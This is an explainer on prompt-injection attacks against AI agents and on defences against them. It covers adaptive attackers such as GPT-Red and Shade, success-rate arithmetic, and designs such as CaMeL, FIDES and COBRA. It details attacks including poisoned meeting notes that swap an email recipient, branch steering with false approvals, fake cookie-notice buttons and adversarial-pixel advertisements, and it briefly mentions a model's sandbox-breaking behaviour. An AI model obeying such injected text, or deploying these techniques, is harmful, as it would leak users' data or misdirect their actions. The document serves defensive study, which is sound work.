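OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for successful injections. Training against GPT-Red teaches the model to resist these injections while still finishing legitimate tasks. The share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The model now also resists 99.99% of users' direct attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. These results may overstate its resistance to other kinds of attacker, because it was tested against the kind it trained on.

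Progress has also been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for putting a reassuring headline on results that included weaker resistance to injection in Mythos 5. In Anthropic's July browser tests, injections against Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

Both companies have released newer models since September, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describe. The scores above are for the previous generation of models.

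### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark of fixed attacks shows whether a model resists what attackers have already tried. Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Anthropic now warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks through repeated trials.

In the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against older Claude models, then ran it against newer Claude models with 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows Anthropic's September results for models using extended reasoning, with and without the probes Anthropic runs on tool results.

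| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with probes on | Requests answered by an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 95% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 57% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 | None |

The last column explains most of the differences. Fable 5.1 has filters that redirect dangerous cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which is easier to inject. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against cybersecurity misuse therefore made the product more vulnerable to injection, because Opus 4.8 answers some of its users' requests.

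The test is harsher than real life because Shade was trained on the same scenarios used to score it, but it is also more lenient because Shade didn't adapt to the newest models. Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic acknowledges that this version's attacks have a high success rate.

Results look much better when several defences are combined. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. When the model used extended reasoning without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. With probes on incoming text and a classifier on outgoing tool calls, they succeeded in none, so the result depended on these safeguards as well as training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the problem might be over for browsers. However, in September Anthropic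 described its browser attacks as ones developed against Opus 4.7 and then reused. An attacker working against the full set of current defences might do better.

### What a small rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

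| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model is made ten times more robust, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. How much this hinders the attacker depends on the money and effort each attempt takes, which is almost none for an email.

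Real attempts are rarely independent, though. If an attack always works on one target in a hundred and never works on the other 99, its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target still have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once.

In Anthropic's July tests of computer use, Opus 5 with extended reasoning failed in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If failures had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at least one failure in their 200 attempts. An older result shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts had been independent, the rates would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

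Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts than on the first, and an attack that works once may work again on every agent that uses the same model. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise each agent that summarises it.

Operators can change the sum by limiting attempts. With a cap of ten, the chance of success at a 1% rate falls from 63% to 9.6%. They can also block senders they catch. If the operator notices a share $q$ of failed attempts and blocks the sender each time, the chance that the sender ever succeeds is

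$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

When $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 10%, this comes to about 9%, however long the sender keeps trying. If the operator noticed half of the failures, it would fall to 2%. David C recommends logging enough of an agent's activity to notice failures, since failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining their method.

Blocking works less well when attackers can replace their accounts. Ten new addresses would raise the 9% back to about 62%. An attack on a public web page may have no account to block, and the operator won't see any failures from an attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent.

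### Whether a low rate is good enough

One side in the dispute treats injection as a risk to manage. People fall for fraud too, and companies limit the risk by training staff, capping payments and requiring a second signature on large ones. On this view, if a model resists better than an employee would, it makes little sense to reject it because it sometimes fails. Anthropic similarly argues that its adaptive tests overstate the danger, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with each attempt. It calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities and relies on several layers of defence. According to PYMNTS, an earlier 1% attack success rate for an adaptive attacker still represented meaningful risk.

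OpenAI's position is similar. It calls Astra its most robust model against injection so far, and also trains it to ask for the user's approval before making certain purchases or sending certain messages. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 the company said prompt injection might never be fully solved.

The other side holds that a security boundary must withstand any input an attacker chooses. On this view, an average over many attacks is the wrong measure because an attacker needs only one that works. Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security takes this side. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he calls injection an unsolved architectural problem and wants defenders to put more effort into limiting what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

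The comparison with fraud is useful, but AI agents are more alike than the people fraudsters target. Thousands of companies can run the same model with the same weaknesses, whereas a trick that fools one accountant may fail on the next. A developer can also correct every copy of a model at once, which no employer can do with staff. Whether this similarity helps attackers or defenders more depends on how much damage an attack does before anyone notices it.

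A low rate may be enough for an agent that issues small refunds, because the company can absorb some losses and correct its mistakes. It is much weaker protection for the budget agent, because a single email can send the contracts to the contractor, and the user can't recall them.

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, also treats injection as a risk to manage, but is stricter about where to use agents. He accepts that marking and training reduce the risk, but warns buyers about products that promise to stop injection. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. For systems that go ahead, he wants designers to concentrate on safeguards that limit what the system can do without depending on a model's judgement.

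## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

Detectors miss some attacks, and models trained to resist them still obey some. A designer can instead arrange the software so that no tool result can add an action, whether or not it is poisoned. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model is unlikely to offer this guarantee, so they describe six design patterns for agents that do less.

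| Pattern | How it works | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results | Any task that involves reading a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any result | Changing the list in response to a result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a second step combines the answers | Detailed answers and comparisons between documents |
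| Dual model | A planner model decides on the tool calls, and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text | A planner that knows what the agent has found |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program in advance, including its calls to quarantined models | Handling situations that the program doesn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply | Replies that draw on the details of the request |

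An action selector suits a customer service chatbot that only sends people a link to their last order or to the right settings page. It couldn't handle the budget notes because it would never see them. Map-reduce suits sorting tasks, such as finding this month's invoices to send to the accounts department, because a separate model can check whether each file is an invoice. A poisoned file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same by writing a real one.

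Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, the person typing the request. Someone might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the request so it can't influence the quote. Poisoned text in the database would still reach the model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the other three patterns for an email and calendar assistant, which resembles the budget agent. In all three, untrusted text does not influence which actions the agent chooses.

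### Committing to a list of calls

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager and gives the manager's address. The agent plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email to that address. Because it fixes this plan before reading the calendar, a poisoned calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient. The entry can still change the body of the email, which the agent writes after reading the calendar.

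*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) contrasts fixing the plan first with the ordinary agent loop, in which every new tool result can influence the model's next decision. If the planner finishes before the first result arrives, tool results can't influence its decisions.

The protection depends on what carries out the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues allow the executor to be a full agent that works out how to complete each step. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that even with a fixed high-level plan, an attacker can still influence a model that chooses its actions by looking at the live page. A step such as "deal with the meeting notes" leaves almost every action to be chosen during execution.

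Del Rosario and colleagues suggest giving the executor only the tools for its current step, so that an agent adding up costs cannot send email. This confines an attack to one step, but the step that sends the email still needs the email tool. They also describe agents that revise their plan when a step fails. If the planner reads the failed result to make the revision, an attacker's text in it can shape the new plan.

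### Two models and a controller

The budget task is harder than the calendar task because Ruth's address is in the notes. Some model has to read them, and the plan has to use what that model finds. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to do this without showing the notes to the planner. His design has a privileged model (the planner), a quarantined model and a controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together as follows:

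1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email under the name `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name without showing it to the planner.
3. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
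4. The planner writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`. The controller replaces the name with the summary and shows the reply to the user.

Willison gives the quarantined model no tools because he assumes it could be compromised at any moment. In the more recent *SPA* design (2026), the quarantined model also has no memory of the plan, and the interface forces its reply into a format that the planner chose beforehand. The format doesn't prevent a free-text field from containing an injection or an address field from containing the wrong address.

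Willison allows one exception to the rule that the planner never sees the quarantined model's output. If the output must be one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can verify that it is in the set and then pass it to the planner. A category name chosen in advance can't carry a new instruction, though it may be the wrong category for the email.

He called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner wastes all the effort. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, so any website text pasted into a request reaches the planner. An attacker can steal private data without a tool call by getting instructions into the summary on the user's screen, if the user follows them. The instructions might be to copy a block of encoded text, which contains the data,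 into a form on the attacker's site.

### CaMeL's program

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) wrote that it seemed to be an important advance, and quoted an article that credited CaMeL with treating language models as untrusted parts of a secure system.

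*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a later extension of the system, describes how the original works. The planner reads the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model as it would any other function, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable.

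The restrictions on Python rule out constructs that would make a program's behavior hard to predict, such as open-ended `while` loops. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the restrictions don't go far enough because, for example, an error partway through a Python program can change which lines run next. It recommends replacing Python with a small language designed for security.

For the request about the budget meeting, the planner might write this:

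```python
files = search_files("budget meeting", day="Monday")
notes = open_file(files[0])
address = ask_quarantined("Find Ruth's email address.", notes, EmailAddress)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these notes.", notes, Text)
send_email(to=address, subject="Budget meeting", body=summary)
```

The last item in each call to the quarantined model is the type of answer it must return. The plan specifies that `address` will hold an email address, but the planner never receives the address itself. The table shows what happens when the interpreter runs these five lines on clean notes and on the contractor's three poisoned versions.

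| Notes | `address` | `summary` | Tools called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ruth's | Accurate | Search, open, send |
| With an added order to email the contracts | Ruth's, or another if the quarantined model obeys text in the notes | Accurate, or false if the model obeys | Search, open, send |
| With Ruth's address replaced | The contractor's | Accurate | Search, open, send |
| With a false claim that finance approved the budget | Ruth's | Probably repeats the claim | Search, open, send |

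The instruction to email the contracts fails even if it completely fools the quarantined model, because that model can only return an address and a piece of text, and no line of the program opens the contracts.

The other two versions work as well as before. The contractor's email address is valid, so the type check accepts it, and the false approval reaches Ruth inside a summary she has reason to trust. As with the refund email, a more capable model wouldn't reliably help.

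The harm from the false address depends on the rest of the program. The contractor can already read the notes, so a summary of them reveals little, and the main harm is that Ruth doesn't get her email. If the user had also asked the agent to attach the confidential full budget, the same swap would send the contractor a document they had no right to see. CaMeL's labeling is meant to catch this. In a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an address that the quarantined model extracts from an email keeps its untrusted label, and a rule can check that label before the message is sent.

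Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, uses a payment to separate what a fixed plan stops from what it doesn't. A user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the plan makes one payment to whichever payee the invoice names. Suppose the model obeys anything the invoice tells it to do:

- An invoice that says to change the payee to Mallory produces one payment to Mallory. An ordinary invoice with Mallory's name in the payee field would have done the same, so the attacker gains nothing by writing an instruction.
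- An invoice that says to pay Mallory £1,000 as well produces two payments. No invoice could make the plan do that if the model treated the text purely as data.
- An invoice that says to delete Bob's email afterwards produces a deletion, which is not part of the plan at all.

Dongol counts only the second and third as failures to resist injection. Paying Mallory still harms the user, but the fault lies in a plan that takes the payee from the invoice, and Dongol's remedy is to change the plan. For example, the agent could look up Bob's account in the user's own records.

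### What control-flow integrity guarantees

An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a plan made only from trusted information. The term comes from software security, where it means that a running program can follow only the paths its designers allowed, which rules out the kind of hijacking that a buffer overflow makes possible. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the definition to agents. They count the user's request and the tool descriptions as trusted, and they require the plan to be a program that, given the tools' results, fully determines which tools to call and in what order.

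In symbols, let $q$ be the trusted information and $u$ everything that the tools return. The planner turns $q$ into a program $P_q$, and running the program produces a sequence of tool calls

$$c = P_q(u).$$

An attacker who controls part of $u$ can affect $c$, but can't affect $P_q$. Whatever the attacker writes, the sequence belongs to the set

$$\{\,P_q(u') : u' \text{ is any possible set of tool results}\,\}.$$

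For the budget program, this set contains only one complete sequence of tools: search, open, send. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this is because the planner, which controls the tools, never receives the content in which an instruction could hide, and the quarantined model, which is given that content, has no tools.

The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's skill or number of attempts, which is a big advantage over a low attack success rate. However, it requires a bug-free interpreter and trusted information that is actually safe. For example, a malicious tool description would reach the planner directly, and when one agent passes work to another, untrusted text can end up in the second agent's instructions.

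The guarantee is also only as strict as the plan. A program could query the quarantined model after every step to choose the next tool, with a branch for each possible answer. It would satisfy the definition, but an attacker who manipulated the quarantined model's answers could call any tool in any order. CaMeL's programs are useful because they are much narrower than that.

Some products use a similar separation but don't provide the same guarantee. Google says the main planning model in Chrome's agent reads web pages to decide what to do next, and acknowledges that this makes the model inherently vulnerable to injection. A second model, which Google says was partly inspired by the dual-model pattern and CaMeL, checks the first model's output. An attack now works only if both models make a mistake, but the defence still relies on their judgement because no plan exists before the agent reads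 the page.

### Steering between planned branches

Most real tasks involve some conditions. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the full budget to the auditors if the notes show that finance has approved it. The planner has to write both outcomes into the program:

```python
approved = ask_quarantined("Has finance approved the budget?", notes, YesNo)
if approved:
    budget = open_file("Full budget")
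    send_email(to="auditors@example.com", subject="Budget", body=budget)
else:
    tell_user("The notes don't show that finance has approved the budget.")
```

If the contractor adds a false approval to the notes, the quarantined model answers yes and the agent sends the budget. The program hasn't changed, and no instruction has reached the planner. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, where untrusted data makes the agent take a branch that was already in the plan but is wrong in the circumstances.

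Limiting the quarantined model to yes or no doesn't prevent the attack, because one wrong answer is enough. But the attack can only cause what the branch allows. Here the user supplied the auditors' address, so the budget reaches the right people too early. If the program also took the address from the notes, the contractor could get the budget by writing two false statements.

A program without loops that has $k$ separate yes-or-no questions has at most $2^k$ paths, and an attacker who controls all the answers can choose among them. Foerster and colleagues counted the branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks. The average plan had 3.7 branches, of which only 1.9 depended on a model's answer about outside data. Two such questions allow at most four paths, which a person could check by hand. Agents that operate a screen need far more branches.

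### Planning clicks before seeing the screen

A computer-use agent works through the same interface as a person. It receives a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and then looks at the next screenshot. A planner can't know in advance where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it. Foerster and colleagues argue that it can still plan ahead by writing a branch for each situation the agent might meet at a given step, because those situations are fairly predictable even though no one could list every possible screen.

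They built a version of CaMeL in which the quarantined model can interpret images, and they told the planner to organise every step in three parts. One of their test tasks asks the agent to open the natural products database on a website about medicines. The planner's program begins roughly like this:

1. Observe. The program asks the quarantined model to describe whether the screen shows a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop.
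2. Verify. It asks for a comparison between that description and a prediction the planner wrote in advance, such as "we are viewing a website", and gets back OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. Act. If the answer is OK, it asks the quarantined model for the coordinates of the site's search box, clicks there and types. If not, other branches open a browser or use the address bar.

The planner writes the click without having the search box's location. The interpreter passes the coordinates along as a value, just as it does with Ruth's address. Other branches deal with common obstacles such as cookie notices, which the program dismisses by looking for the button using four different descriptions.

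The resulting plans averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for AgentDojo tasks. About half of the planned steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On 60 tasks, the three-part method raised the number solved within three attempts from 11 to 35.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in one attempt without separation. The separated agent solved 62 of them with five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) with one attempt. Extra attempts help a user only if someone can tell which one worked. However, the test excluded tasks that the ordinary agent had failed, so the separated agent could get no credit for solving those.

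They also report that separation improved the results of small open models by up to 19%. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, completed 24.4% of all OSWorld tasks by itself, and the separated system that used it for perception completed 29.0%. But the separated system had three attempts to UI-TARS's one. With one attempt, it would have scored 22.0%, slightly below UI-TARS alone.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, had up to five attempts at each of 361 tasks. The model completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in the paper's separated system, which also had extra security checks. The separated agent therefore completed about three-quarters as many tasks as the ordinary one.

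The planner doesn't always have to write the whole program at once. In Fides, a related system, it writes one call at a time and sees the names of earlier results but not their contents. Foerster and colleagues found that this worked for screens only if the planner could also see answers to yes-or-no questions about the hidden contents, because otherwise it couldn't choose a branch. But a planner that can keep asking such questions can eventually reconstruct the hidden text, so they limited each task to 70 calls and each hidden value to five uses.

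### Fake buttons and doctored images

Control-flow integrity guarantees less for agents that operate a screen than for agents that call ordinary tools. A call that sends an email always sends an email, but a click can open a tab, delete a file or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is under the pointer. An attacker who changes the coordinates can therefore change what the agent does without changing the plan. Long plans also give attackers more chances to steer the agent. An average plan for a computer task had 24 branches that depended on the quarantined model's answers, which allows up to about 17 million paths, although many differ only in harmless ways.

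Foerster and colleagues built two attacks to test this. In the first, an advertisement contains a picture of a cookie notice. Almost every plan for browsing the web includes a step that looks for such a notice and clicks its button, so the quarantined model finds the fake one and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's task, only that the agent's plan will include dismissing cookie notices.

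The second attack uses an advertisement that looks like random noise to a person. The researchers had full access to the UI-TARS model and adjusted the advertisement's pixels over 2,000 rounds until the model gave the response they wanted. When the program asked for the link to the natural products database, the model instead returned the position of a link to a particular drug, with the explanation that the drug was classed as a natural product. Nothing about the answer looked suspicious, because the click landed on a genuine part of the page and the explanation fitted the request.

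They tried two defences. The first compared the quarantined model's answer with the page's underlying code, and it caught 6 of 10 attempts that used a simple version of the fake notice. The second also had an independent model check the screenshot, and it caught 5 of 10 attempts that used a more advanced version. Neither caught the doctored image. The first defence raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the second on 3, almost always by mistaking a real cookie notice for a fake.

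The plan still limits what an attacker can gain. An attacker can send the agent to the wrong website by making the quarantined model give one wrong answer. To steal money, the attacker needs a task that already involves a payment and must falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirmation button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that reads something private and sends something out.

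### Limits attached to each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues tested branch steering on a larger scale, with a benchmark of 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to adjusting medicine doses. In the cases they could run on other agents, the attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a plain dual-model agent. Fixing the plan in advance therefore gave almost no protection against attacks designed to work within it.

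The COBRA system adds limits to the plan. Before the agent sees any page, the planner lists the websites, operations and values each branch may use. Ordinary programs then check every web request and tool call against the current branch's limits. For example, if a branch may only post a comment on a particular project, a misdirected click that would create a new access key fails because that request isn't allowed.

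COBRA reduced the attack success rate to 0%. It blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 attack-free tests and kept 97% of the plain dual-model agent's performance on the benchmark. The 0% is less surprising because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits for that branch. An attacker can still use a false statement to steer COBRA into the wrong branch if everything the agent then does stays within that branch's limits. In the budget example, a false approval would still send the budget to the auditors.

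Setting the limits also requires a description of what each website can do. On an older benchmark, when COBRA had only a list of permitted sites, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. It blocked all 14 once it also had a list of each site's operations, but few websites publish such a list. Some values also never appear in a request. If an online shop's checkout request includes the items but not the total, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement or a customer review may display a false one.

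## Labelling data and checking each tool call

A plan made before the agent reads anything fixes which tools the agent calls, but the contractor can still supply the values that go into those calls. If the contractor replaces Ruth's address in the budget notes, the agent sends the one email it planned, but to the wrong person. To catch this, the software running the agent must keep a record that the address came from a document an outsider can edit. In information-flow control, the software attaches a label to each piece of data, works out labels for everything the agent derives from it, and checks the labels before each tool call.

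### How labels combine

A label usually records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. Code around each tool attaches the label when data enters the agent. The labels stay outside the model, so nothing written in an email or document can change them.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive combination of their labels. Suppose A, B and C may read one report, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a summary of both:

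$$\{A,B,C\}\cap\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}$$

The symbol $\cap$ means the names that appear on both lists. A can't read the summary because it might reveal the second report, and D can't because it might reveal the first. If two documents have no readers in common, nobody may read a summary of both. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) explained why labels have to combine this way. Suppose a program may not write a secret number $a$ to a public file but may write $a+b$. It could set $b$ to zero and write the sum, which is $a$. The label on a result therefore has to be at least as restrictive as the label on each input. It needn't be more restrictive, because if $a$ and $b$ may each go into a file separately, so may their combination. Labels that meet these conditions form a mathematical structure called a lattice.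 In such a system, a series of steps is secure if each step is, so software can check one step at a time.

The rule is cautious when applied to language models. If the quarantined model reads ten documents and uses only one, its answer still gets the combined label of all ten, because the software can't determine exactly which of them influenced the answer.

In the budget example, suppose the user, Ruth and the contractor can open the notes, but only the user, Ruth and the finance director can open the full budget. The labels would be as follows:

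| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Untrusted | User, Ruth, contractor |
| Address found in the notes | Untrusted | User, Ruth, contractor |
| Summary of the notes | Untrusted | User, Ruth, contractor |
| Full budget | Trusted | User, Ruth, finance director |
| Email containing the summary and the full budget | Untrusted | User, Ruth |

### Two policies for tool calls

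Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft agent whose monitor checks labels like these. It has two basic policies, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call trusted action and permitted flow:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the planner decided on it in a trusted context, before any untrusted data had entered that context. Arguments that the designer considers sensitive must also be trusted.
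- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient may read that data. If $R$ is the set of recipients and $S$ is the set of permitted readers, this means $R\subseteq S$.

For an email, the designer might require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message, since people often want an assistant to send summaries of outside text. The table shows both policies applied to the budget task, assuming the contractor also uses the false address to open the notes. The monitor therefore classes that address as a permitted reader's.

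| Email | Source of the address | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to Ruth | Notes | Denied | Allowed |
| Summary to the contractor | Notes | Denied | Allowed |
| Summary and full budget to Ruth | Notes | Denied | Allowed |
| Summary and full budget to the contractor | Notes | Denied | Denied |
| Summary repeating a false approval, to Ruth | User's request | Allowed | Allowed |

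Trusted action stops the false address because it came from the notes, regardless of whether it is correct. Ruth's real address would have the same label if it came from the notes, so the monitor would deny that email too. This is the trade-off for messages that look the same, and here the monitor refuses both. The agent can avoid the problem by getting the address from a source the contractor can't edit, such as the user's own contacts.

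Permitted flow does distinguish Ruth from the contractor when the email includes the full budget. The budget has its own list of readers, which the monitor can check and the contractor can't alter. The policy limits what the contractor can achieve by influencing the agent, but an injected order could still make the agent send the budget to the finance director at the wrong moment.

Designers can require a tool call to pass both policies or allow it if it passes either one. Requiring both would block every email in the table whose address came from the notes. Accepting either would let the budget reach Ruth and keep it from the contractor, but it would also let the contractor receive the summary meant for Ruth.

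The false approval passes both policies because the recipient is trusted, Ruth may read the notes, and the message is allowed to be untrusted. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email contains instructions for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. They point out that a stricter policy requiring the message to be trusted would also block honest summaries of untrusted text. They suggest that the software could instead show users which text is untrusted. Ruth would then have a warning, but she still wouldn't know which sentence was false.

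These decisions are only as good as the original labels. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which could justify trusting that field but not the body of the email. They infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. For their tests on AgentDojo, they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. Developers of a real agent have no such list and would have to work out which fields an attacker could write to.

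### Hiding results, and the cost of looking

FIDES's planner chooses one call at a time. If it read the notes, its context would become untrusted, and the monitor would deny any later call that required a trusted decision. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, following Willison's dual-model design. Each variable keeps the label of the data it came from. In the budget task, the planner calls the email tool by passing only the names of the variables that hold the address and the summary. The software fills in the stored values, and the monitor checks their labels before the email goes out.

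The decision to send an email is trusted here because no untrusted text has reached the planner. But the address is still labelled untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient will deny the call.

FIDES hides data only if seeing it would make the label on the planner's context more restrictive. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner might see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. The planner sees more than it would in a design that hides every result, but partial data can lead it to guess. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the hidden description. The change broke no policy, because only trusted data had influenced the planner's decision.

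Some tasks require the planner to read the hidden text, such as when the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in the notes. FIDES lets the planner inspect a variable, but the planner's context then takes on the untrusted label, and later calls inherit it. If the notes include the contractor's order to email the contracts, the planner may attempt the call. The monitor will deny it under the trusted action policy because the context is untrusted, and under the permitted flow policy if the contractor isn't allowed to read the contracts. But the trusted action policy will also block legitimate tasks in the notes, such as booking a meeting room.

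CaMeL also labels values and checks them at each tool call. Its planner can't revise the program based on what the agent reads, which means the planner's context always stays trusted, but CaMeL can't handle a to-do list whose contents the planner didn't predict. FIDES can read the list and change its plan, but it is then allowed to do less.

Costa and colleagues tested how much the policy checks add to hiding data. They ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using a fixed style of attack that names the agent's tools. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES without policy checks, 21 succeeded, because its planner could still inspect poisoned text and act on it. With the checks on, none succeeded. They did not count attacks that changed only the agent's text, such as one that made it recommend a particular destination.

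The policies in these tests were also looser than those in the budget example, because trusted action ignored the labels on arguments. The agent could send an email if the recipients were permitted readers or the planner's context was trusted. Costa and colleagues justify the second option by assuming that when the planner decides to release data in a trusted context, it does so intentionally. That assumption fails if the address is hidden in a variable. The planner would intend to send the full budget to Ruth, and its context would still be trusted, but the email would go to the contractor. The absence of successful attacks is therefore evidence that FIDES stops injected orders, but not that the tested version stops false addresses.

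### Which tasks need the planner to look

Costa and colleagues sort tasks by what the planner has to learn from tool results. A task is data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same response solve it whatever data the tools hold. In symbols, let $[\![t]\!](d)$ be the set of sequences that solve task $t$ when the tools hold data $d$. The task is data independent if at least one sequence belongs to all of these sets:

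$$\bigcap_{d\in D}[\![t]\!](d)\neq\varnothing$$

where $D$ contains all the data the tools might hold. Costa and colleagues separate the data-independent tasks that need a quarantined model from those that don't, which gives three groups.

| Type of task | Example | How FIDES handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Data independent | Send the top three emails to someone as a message | Passes the emails along in variables |
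| Data independent with a query | Summarise the top three emails and send the summary | Also has a quarantined model read them |
| Data dependent | Create a calendar event if one of the emails requests a meeting | Lets the planner learn something from the emails before it chooses the next call |

They put 26 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in the first group, 51 in the second and 20 in the third. The mix varies widely by type of work. Seven of the 16 banking tasks are data dependent, compared with 2 of the 40 office tasks.

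FIDES can limit how much information reaches the planner in a data-dependent task. For the calendar event, the quarantined model first checks whether there is a meeting request, and the planner reads only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

The yes-or-no answer still comes from untrusted text, so a strict policy would deny the calendar call. Costa and colleagues therefore add the data's type to its label. A policy can then accept decisions based on an untrusted yes or no but reject those based on untrusted free text, because a single yes or no can't carry an instruction.

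But as with branch steering, an attacker may need only one wrong answer. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of a system that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the organisation, and argue that the system must also check whether the source has the authority to approve the release. By that standard, the contractor's "yes" in the budget notes shouldn't count, because the contractor has no authority to speak for the finance department.

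### Relaxing a label on purpose

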